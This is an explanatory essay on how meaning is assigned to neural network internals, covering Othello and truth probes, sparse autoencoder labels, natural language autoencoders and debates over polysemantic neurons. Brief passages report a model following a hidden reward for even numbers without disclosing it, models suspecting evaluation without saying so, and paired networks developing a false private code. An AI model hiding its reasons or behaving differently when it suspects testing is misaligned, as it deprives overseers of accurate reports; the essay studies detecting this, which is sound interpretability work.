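1. Existing theories of representation apply to networks as they are. The abstract considers this unlikely, because most networks have no direct contact with the world and none evolved by natural selection. It is also unclear whether training counts as the right kind of learning.
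2. Existing theories apply with changes. Their defenders would have to show that indirect contact is enough, and that training selects states for tracking the world and not just human descriptions of it. If they can't, a language model's states represent only how people represent things.
3. Networks need a substantially different theory. If the new theory also relied on information and selection, it might turn out to be the second option after all. If it didn't, researchers would have less reason to use the methods of cognitive science on networks.

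The abstract treats the second option as plausible but unproven and encourages philosophers to try the third. Coelho Mollo and Millière's account is a version of the second, and not everyone accepts it. Cojocariu (*How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*, 2026) agrees with them about which kind of connection matters but argues that the problem is still unsolved. Klein (*What do Language Models Model?*, 2025) defends the view that language models are models of the texts they learned from, and does not think this belittles them.

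Researchers also need to know where in the model to look for content. Mallory, in *Representation in LLMs*, argues that language models have several kinds of vehicle, or things that carry content, and that directions among activations carry different contents from the distances between activations. Distances also carry content on a map, where the distances between dots stand for the distances between towns.

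Mallory adds that a relation between activations represents something only if the model's operations use it. For example, if the activations for "Paris", "Lyon" and "Berlin" are spaced like the cities themselves, the spacing represents geography only if the model compares those activations. Attention layers compare activations by multiplying them together. Older recurrent networks compress a text into one running list of numbers and have no operation that compares words this way. An engineer who examines each neuron separately could therefore miss content that depends on how activations relate to one another.

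### Contents that humans lack

A state could also mean something that people have no concept for. Coelho Mollo and Millière take this possibility seriously because the pressures that shape a network during training are very different from those that shape people. The network may track whatever helps it predict, even if that matches no human category.

Cappelen and Dever imagine a system that links hospital patients with migrating birds. This system at least does something familiar, because it sorts things into groups. They also imagine a map-making system that keeps improving its own methods. It might adopt strange projections, then combine distance, time and political ties in one arrangement, until nobody could recognise the result as a map. Even an English sentence from a language model might express a complicated constraint on probabilities rather than a claim that could be true or false.

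Introducing a new word for such a content is hard. Cappelen and Dever's example is "gloobish". Stipulating that "gloobish" means "has the feature that the system picks out when its red light flashes" gives people only a description from outside, as if they had defined a word to mean whatever a certain line of Greek means without being able to read Greek. For "gloobish" to have the same content as the system's state, people would have to connect their use of the word with that state in the right way, and to know which way is right, they need to know what gives the state its content.

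The factors that determine what a model's words mean may also be alien. Much of the training text for GPT-3, an early large language model, came from the web archive Common Crawl. Cappelen and Dever suggest that how the archive extracts and stores text might help determine what GPT-3's words mean, although nothing similar is true of human speech.

If any fact about a system could give it content, the idea of content would be empty. Someone could insist that a pet rock means "it is snowing" because of where its crystals are. One way to exclude such cases is to ask what role content is supposed to play, such as letting people judge whether an action or a change of mind was rational. The rock's crystals don't help anyone judge it in this way. But an AI system can guide an economy well or badly, and facts about how the system works might give its states contents that explain why.

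The SmartCredit neuron with the output 13,483 could have an alien content. It might track a mixture of income, online habits and payment dates that has no name but helps to predict the assessors' scores. The engineer could list every kind of applicant who activates it and still be unable to tell Lucie what they have in common. The bank could give her the nearest human category, such as "careless with money", but she might be careless without activating the neuron, or activate it without being careless.

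## Experiments that assign meaning to internal states

Researchers label internal states without an agreed theory of what gives those states their content. To support a claim that a state is about a disc on a game board, a bridge or a safety test, they can show that the state is active when the thing is present (correlation) or that changing the state changes the output in a way that fits the label (intervention). Many labels are supported only by correlation, and even when both kinds of evidence support a label, a different label can fit equally well.

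### Black and white, or mine and theirs

Othello is a board game in which players capture each other's discs by flipping them from black to white or the reverse. In the early 2020s, Li and colleagues trained a small language model only on lists of Othello moves, without ever showing it a board, and it learned to continue the lists with legal moves. The researchers then trained probes to predict from the model's activations whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes, which only add up weighted activations, did poorly, but more flexible, non-linear probes did well.

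In 2023, Nanda and colleagues relabelled each disc as "mine" or "theirs" from the point of view of the player about to move, and linear probes then worked. Friedman and Duede use the case to warn that researchers can project their own concepts onto a network.

Some algebra shows how the labels could matter so much. Let t be 1 if Black is about to move and 0 if White is, and let m be 1 if a disc belongs to the player about to move. The disc is black whenever t and m are equal. Suppose the network encodes t and m separately, and a linear probe answers "black" when w₁t + w₂m + c is positive. The two cases with a black disc require

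w₁ + w₂ + c > 0 and c > 0, so w₁ + w₂ + 2c > 0.

The two cases with a white disc require

w₁ + c < 0 and w₂ + c < 0, so w₁ + w₂ + 2c < 0.

No weights can satisfy both. A linear probe can read ownership directly from m, but it can't read colour, even though the activations contain all the information about colour.

Both teams also changed the activations so that the probe would output a different board, and the model's moves changed to fit that board. Correlation and intervention therefore both support the claim that the model keeps track of the board. But intervening in a single position can't show which set of labels is right, because changing a disc from "mine" to "theirs" also changes its colour. Only a comparison across both players' turns can distinguish the labels. If the same change to the activations makes a black disc white on Black's turn and a white disc black on White's turn,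 it changes ownership. The evidence favours "mine or theirs", since the same linear probe works on both players' turns.

According to Friedman and Duede, Yuan and Søgaard showed in 2025 that some of the main results generalise. These experiments don't show whether the states are about discs or only about patterns in lists of moves, because in a game with fixed rules those patterns always match the discs exactly.

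### Looking for truth inside a language model

If an internal state showed whether a language model takes a statement to be true, researchers could use it to check the model's answers for dishonesty. To look for such a state, they give a model sentences such as "China is bigger than the Vatican", record the activations at one layer, and train a probe to classify each sentence as true or false from the activations alone.

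Azaria and Mitchell reported some success with this method in 2023, but their evidence was correlational, and they had trained their probes on affirmative statements. Levinstein and Herrmann then tested the method on negated statements, such as "Paris is not in Germany", and it failed, which showed that the probes were not detecting truth in general.

Later work by Bürger and colleagues suggests a reason. They found two directions among the activations that track truth, one of which depends on whether the statement is negated. In simplified form, let τ be +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let p be +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The part of the activation that concerns truth is then

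τ g + τ p s,

where g is the general direction and s is the one that switches sign with negation. For affirmative statements this equals τ(g + s), so a probe trained only on those learns to measure activations along g + s. Negated statements produce τ(g − s), and measuring that along g + s gives

τ(‖g‖² − ‖s‖²).

If g and s are equally long, the result is zero for every negated statement, and the probe does no better than chance. If s is longer, the probe classifies true negated statements as false. Training on both affirmative and negated statements can produce a direction that works for both.

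Marks and Tegmark reported in 2024 that sufficiently large models have a clear linear structure for truth, which carries over from one set of statements to another. They also made the models treat true statements as false, or false ones as true, by changing activations, so the evidence for a truth-related state is causal as well as correlational.

In May 2026, Friedman and Duede still found no consensus on whether such states amount to beliefs. One reason is that it remains unclear how much models rely on the states when they produce ordinary answers. Another is that rival labels, such as "reasonable" or "widely believed by experts", apply to nearly the same statements as "true". These are hard to tell apart because researchers usually label statements according to what experts believe. Statements that nobody has an opinion about, such as those giving the product of two large numbers, would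 help because researchers can check them with a calculator. But the model must also be able to work out the answer, or the probe may have nothing to find.

Even a perfect truth probe would reveal only some of a model's beliefs. Chalmers distinguishes occurrent attitudes, which are active at a given moment, from dispositional ones, which a system keeps even when they are inactive. People believe Paris is the capital of France even while asleep. In a network, activations would encode the occurrent attitudes, and weights would encode the dispositional ones. A probe that reads activations can detect a model's judgement about Paris only while the model is processing text about Paris.

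### Naming the items in a dictionary

Researchers choose a probe's label before training it, but they label the items in a sparse autoencoder's large dictionary only after training has produced them. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, point out that the autoencoder's training rewards only the accurate rebuilding of activations from a few items at a time. Whether anyone can understand the items does not affect the training.

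Researchers usually label each item based on the passages that activate it, then score the label by how well it predicts the item's activity, as Heap and colleagues did in their tests of random networks. Researchers at OpenAI first automated this procedure in 2023, for the neurons of GPT-2. They warned that the procedure can't distinguish a label for what a neuron does from a label for something merely correlated with it, so a label with a good score may fail on different data.

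A label can also score highly but be incomplete. For the SmartCredit neuron N, the label "late payments" correctly predicts for 95% of applicants whether N is active, but it misses a fifth of the cases in which N is active. "Late payments or a gap in the record" scores 100%, so it ranks higher under the procedure even if N is supposed to detect late payments.

The label for the best-known sparse autoencoder feature has stronger support. In 2024, researchers at Anthropic found a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet that became active on text mentioning the Golden Gate Bridge, in several languages, and on pictures of the bridge. When they set the feature's activation far above its normal maximum, the model began to describe itself as the bridge. The correlations and the intervention both support the label "Golden Gate Bridge". They don't rule out every similar label, such as "San Francisco's most famous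 landmark", but the model's description of itself fits the first label better.

A label based on what activates a unit can miss what the unit does. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that pushes the model towards the word "John" when the subject is either the password-cracking tool John the Ripper or the author of the fourth Gospel. The automated description of when the neuron activates doesn't mention John. Someone who looked only at the inputs would see two unrelated subjects and miss the label that is obvious from the output.

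The published scores don't translate directly into a percentage of wrong labels, because a label may be accurate for strong activations and wrong for weak ones, or may describe the inputs correctly without describing the output. Labels may also change with the collection of text that researchers use. Even accurate labels would cover only what the autoencoder captures. Bushnaq (2024) estimated in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* that replacing a model's activations at one layer with the best autoencoders' reconstructions usually left it predicting text no better than a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power.

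### Turning activations into sentences

A dictionary item stands for a single concept at best, whereas a sentence can express a whole proposition. In May 2026, researchers at Anthropic published a method that produces sentences. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, combine two networks, both made from copies of the language model they want to interpret:

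- The verbaliser turns an activation into text. It receives a prompt that asks for a description, with the activation inserted where a word would normally go.
- The reconstructor turns the text back into an activation. It is a copy of the model cut off after the layer that the activation came from.

The verbaliser writes a description z of an activation h, and the reconstructor produces its own version, ĥ, from z alone. Training rewards the verbaliser for making ‖h − ĥ‖², the squared distance between the two activations, as small as possible. It also adjusts the reconstructor to reduce the same distance. The usual measure of success is the fraction of variance explained,

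1 − E‖h − ĥ‖² / E‖h − h̄‖²,

where h̄ is the average activation. Guessing the average every time gives 0, and perfect reconstruction gives 1. For three Claude models, the method reached between 0.6 and 0.8.

This objective doesn't require the text to be readable or true. In early experiments, some verbalisers produced garbled text while their reconstruction scores rose. The researchers therefore first train both networks on summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5, which they prompt to imagine what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of a passage. They then penalise the verbaliser for departing from that style. These steps keep the text in fluent English, but one model's guesses about another model influence the descriptions from the start.

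### Editing a description to change the output

Earlier work had found that Claude 3.5 Haiku could choose a rhyme before writing the line. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave the same opening line, about a man grabbing a carrot, to Claude Opus 4.6. At the end of that line, the verbaliser's text mentioned a rabbit. The researchers tested this by editing the text. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese", then ran both versions through the reconstructor and subtracted one result from the other:

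Δ = ĥ(edited) − ĥ(original).

Adding a multiple of Δ to the model's real activation changed the rhyme about half the time, usually to "mouse" or "house". This intervention is evidence that the description identified something the model uses. But the edited text contained the word "mouse", so Δ may simply have made that word more likely.

Another experiment avoids this problem. The researchers asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, but its instructions included a line of code that rewarded even numbers. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, though the descriptions of its activations did. The researchers then edited the descriptions to mention a penalty instead of a reward, and used the difference between the original and edited descriptions to alter a single activation. After this change, the model gave odd numbers more often than after a random change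 of the same kind.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take this as evidence that the text captured what the model believed about the reward. Šekrst and Geld accept that the state affects the choice, but argue that the state could equally represent the instructions or be a disposition to give a certain kind of answer. The experiment is also fragile, because changing the size of the reward changed how often the model chose even numbers, and the behaviour did not seem to recur in the public version of the model.

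Other evidence comes from training data. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The descriptions of the model's internal states mentioned Russian long before the model wrote any, in one case before the user mentioned vodka. The researchers therefore suspected faulty training examples, and they found some in which somebody had translated the prompt into English but left the reply in the original language. The descriptions only correlated with the behaviour, but the training data gives an independent reason to think the model had learned to guess a user's "real" language.

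The most important claim for safety is that the method can detect when a model suspects it is being tested but doesn't say so. On 10 of 16 evaluations, the descriptions indicated this suspicion in more than 5% of transcripts. In seven of those ten, the model never voiced it. Rewriting the prompts to be more realistic tended to lower the rate at which the descriptions indicated suspicion. Šekrst and Geld reply that a state that tracks artificial wording or benchmark format would change in the same way. The experiments show that some internal state differs between tests and ordinary use, but they don't show that its content is "this is a test".

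### Informative descriptions that are mostly false

The verbaliser also makes things up. Given a text about the records of a Korean dynasty, it might name a king whom the text never mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that its claims about a text's theme were more reliable than those about details, and that claims were more likely to be true if they recurred at neighbouring words. They recommend reading the descriptions for themes and checking any conclusion with another method.

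*Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) measured confabulation in four natural language autoencoders that Anthropic had released for models with public weights. A judge model split each description of an activation into separate claims and compared them with the original text. Depending on the autoencoder, the text contradicted or did not support between 76% and 93% of the claims.

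The same descriptions were informative enough that a judge model, reading only the description, picked the true continuation of the text from ten candidates about 97–99% of the time. An example shows how both results are possible. The original text gave a singer's stage name and then his real name, Di'Jonn Grizzell. The description contained the names "Kristopher Ellis", "Scott Gellell" and "Tracy Ellzell". All three are wrong, but a reader can still tell that the text gave somebody's real name.

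The figure of 76–93% is the share of claims that the judge found unsupported by the text, and some of those claims may be true of the activation. If a model is planning to write about a rabbit, a description that mentions a rabbit may be correct, but the judge would count it as unsupported because no rabbit has appeared in the text. However, a plan can't explain why a description gives the wrong name for someone the text has just named.

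Better training does not clearly reduce false claims. In the Claude models, their rate stayed roughly flat as reconstruction improved. When Lek and colleagues trained autoencoders for three other models, unsupported claims and badly written passages both increased as reconstruction improved.

### Whether reconstruction shows that the text is true

A good reconstruction shows that the text contains enough information to pick out the activation, but Šekrst and Geld argue that it doesn't show that the text is true. They imagine a description that lists words that activate the state, such as "sorry" and "unfortunately", and adds that the model is deciding to soften bad news. If the list alone is enough to locate the activation, someone could replace the added claim with a false one, for example that the model is estimating the reader's social class. The score would change only as much as the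 new words changed the reconstructed activation.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that deleting true claims from a description hurt reconstruction more than deleting false ones, which is some evidence that the truth of the claims matters for reconstruction. However, deleting false claims related to the text also hurt more than deleting unrelated ones. Šekrst and Geld think this pattern shows that reconstruction depends on how close the claims are to the subject, and that true claims help more because they tend to be closest. All the deleted claims were about the input text, so the experiment didn't test claims about what the model was trying to do.

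In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) tested individual claims by replacing each one with a false alternative and running the reconstructor again. For an autoencoder for Qwen-2.5-7B, reconstruction got noticeably worse for only about 2% of 1,517 specific claims. This is a lower bound, because the test also missed many claims about topics the activation was known to encode. Paraphrasing a description hardly affected its score, but hiding its main words lowered it sharply. The score therefore depended on the description's gist, and a wrong name or date barely changed it.

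Reconstruction can also fail to reward true information. If h and the reconstructor's guess u both have length 1, then ‖h − u‖² = 2 − 2h·u. Let μ be the average of all the activations that fit a description. The smallest expected error that any guess can achieve is

2 − 2‖μ‖.

Lek and colleagues illustrate the consequence with four equally likely activations that point up, down, left and right. The activations average to zero, so the smallest expected error is 2. A description that correctly rules out up and down gives the reader a lot of information, but left and right also average to zero, so the error is still 2 and the verbaliser gains nothing by including it. Their alternative rewards descriptions for narrowing down the possible activations, not just for improving a single guess. It kept most of the gains in usefulness and limited the growth in unsupported claims, but did not eliminate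 such claims.

The two networks may also develop a private code. Dingeto trained small autoencoders on invented stories and market scenes, where the correct description of every activation was known. In all five standard runs, the verbaliser came to use false wording that its reconstructor relied on. Suppose the verbaliser writes "green" whenever an applicant has paid late, and the reconstructor has learned that "green" means late payment. The reconstruction is then excellent even though the sentence is false in English. When Dingeto gave the descriptions to a separately trained reconstructor, the false wording lost most of its effect, while true claims kept theirs. But Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found little sign of a code in the Claude models, because paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French reduced the scores only slightly.

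In this private code, "green" carries information about late payments, and training kept the word for that reason. By the standards of Coelho Mollo and Millière, it could therefore mean "paid late" between these two networks. The verbaliser's description would then be correct in the private code even though it is false in English. Readers need the description to be correct in English, which the reconstruction score doesn't measure.

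Šekrst and Geld suggest listing the claims that identify a state separately from those that describe its role, and treating the second group as hypotheses until interventions have tested them. Dingeto's remedy is to train the language model itself so that a probe can reliably read chosen facts from it. In a small model trained this way, the probe scored a true claim about those facts higher than a false one in about 96% of comparisons, against 82% without the special training. This training works only for facts chosen in advance, so it gives up much of what made the method attractive.

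### A neuron for cats, cars or V shapes

InceptionV1, the image classifier in which researchers had traced curve detectors, contains a neuron that responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars. For years it was the standard example of polysemanticity, the apparent tendency of single neurons to respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with too few neurons stores unrelated things in the same ones. If that is right, researchers have to separate what is stored in the neurons before they can study it, and sparse autoencoders are one way to do this.

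In October 2026, Nick Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had misread its evidence. According to *Media Monitor*'s (2026) summary of reporting by *MIT Technology Review*, Cammarata, who helped to establish the original view and now works at the AI company Goodfire, thinks this neuron responds to a V shape that cats and cars share. On this reading, the neuron detects a single feature, and the old label named two things that have it.

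The original evidence is that pictures of cats and cars activate the neuron. This correlation fits both labels, but the labels lead to different predictions about other pictures. If the neuron detects V shapes, it should respond to a V drawn in plain lines and respond less to a car photographed from the side. That pattern would be strong evidence against the idea that the neuron combines two unrelated things.

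Cammarata also reinterprets a circuit that he and Olah found in 2019, in which information about cars seemed to spread into several neurons for dogs. They had thought the network was storing the information there, where later neurons could recover it. Cammarata now reports that no later neuron reads that combination of dog neurons. If so, the combination contained information about cars but fails the condition that a network must use information in order to represent something by it.

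Cammarata claims more broadly that most neurons are understandable, including those in language models. Two studies in 2023 had found very few that were. In a preliminary study of the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata and colleagues counted each neuron's positive and negative activations separately. They estimated that about 90% of these halves have one main job, 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. Cammarata warns that these estimates depend on how many weak activations one includes and what one counts as a single job. A neuron in a vision or language model may begin by detecting a simple pattern and then come to detect related ones. In his example, a neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy", and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

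That flexibility is also a weakness, because someone who is determined to find a common thread can nearly always find one. The claim needs tests that a bad label would fail, and a companion study supplies some. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, had AI agents write short descriptions of neurons in the language model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. They tested the descriptions in three ways:

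- A judge model used a description to tell passages that activate the neuron from random text, and was right 95% of the time.
- The researchers switched a neuron off and replaced its strong activations with values predicted from the description. This repaired 73% of the damage that could be repaired.
- They used the description to write new text, which activated the neuron more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

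The first result is a correlation, and an easy one to get, because random text is usually about something else. The second is better evidence because it involves intervention and gives more weight to activations that affect the model's output. The third tests the description on text that wasn't used to write the description. None of the three directly compares a description with its closest rival, such as "V shape" with "cat or car".

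Critics mostly object to what people have concluded from the essay. *Media Monitor* reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University considers it little more than a hunch and doesn't think it makes the underlying problems easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that people understand less than 0.01% of the internal workings of leading models, and objects that the essay gives the public a false impression of the field. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind finds the work interesting but doesn't think it significantly changes the overall outlook. Cammarata agrees that some readers have taken his claims too far and that it is still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

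Cammarata's 90% and Hilton's 0.01% are compatible because they measure different things. Someone could know what each neuron responds to and still not understand how the network uses those responses together. Errors in the labels also accumulate. If 95% of labels were right and the mistakes were independent, an explanation that mentioned 20 neurons would have every label right only about 36% of the time (0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36).

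Individual outputs are harder to explain in larger models. A forum post by inneratom-ai (2026), *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, measured how many neurons 23 models need on each token to keep their predictions almost unchanged. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the total number of neurons rose about twentyfold, so the number needed still rose. Each neuron might be easy to label, but an explanation of any one output would have to cover more of them as models grow.

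The essay may also be right about neurons but not about everything inside a network. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects little superposition in the neurons but does expect it in the residual stream, the running list of numbers that carries information between layers. If so, researchers would still need something like a dictionary to read the residual stream.

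### The theories behind the labels

Few of these experiments mention a theory of content, but each has to count some labels as right and others as wrong, and that standard usually resembles one of the philosophers' theories:

| Evidence for a label | What makes the label right | Closest theory of content |
|---|---|---|
| A probe succeeds | The activations carry information about the property | Informational |
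| The label predicts activity on new text | The thing named is what activates the unit | Informational or causal |
| A change to the state has the expected effect | The state has the right influence on later states and outputs | Conceptual-role |
| The reconstructor rebuilds the activation | The text carries information about the activation | Informational, applied to the text |
| The training data rewarded tracking the property | The state's function is to track it | Teleosemantic |

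Most of the evidence is informational, the kind least able to identify mistakes. This limitation matters little for finding a state and using it to steer a model, but more for judging whether the state misrepresents the world. In Shone and Dunlap's *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), for example, neurons chosen by what activates them and what they add to the output steered models about as well as methods that need training.

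To decide between two labels, a researcher should first look for an input that only one of them fits. Such inputs can separate "mine" from "black", and negated sentences showed that early truth probes did not reliably detect truth. If both labels fit every input, changing the state may show that later layers use it in a way that matches only one label. For example, a neuron with two unrelated triggers may always promote "John". If that test also fails to separate the labels, the training data may show which property was useful for the network to track.

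These tests can give conflicting answers. Suppose the InceptionV1 neuron responds to every V shape, including those in roofs and shirt collars. On an informational theory, it means "V shape" and is never wrong. But training rewarded the network for naming what was in photographs, and may have preserved the response to V shapes because it helped the network recognise cats and cars. A teleosemantic theory might then count the response to a collar as a mistake. Philosophers face the same choice between theories with the frog's brain cells. More experiments on the neuron wouldn't settle that choice, since supporters of both theories would already agree on when the neuron responds and what effects its response has.

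An engineer who faces this choice can report the facts on which both labels agree. For SmartCredit's neuron N, the engineer can tell the bank that late payments and gaps in the record both activate it, and that training on assessors' scores favoured it because it responded to late payments. An applicant who has just changed banks needs both facts to understand what lowered her score and why she has grounds to call the reduction a mistake.
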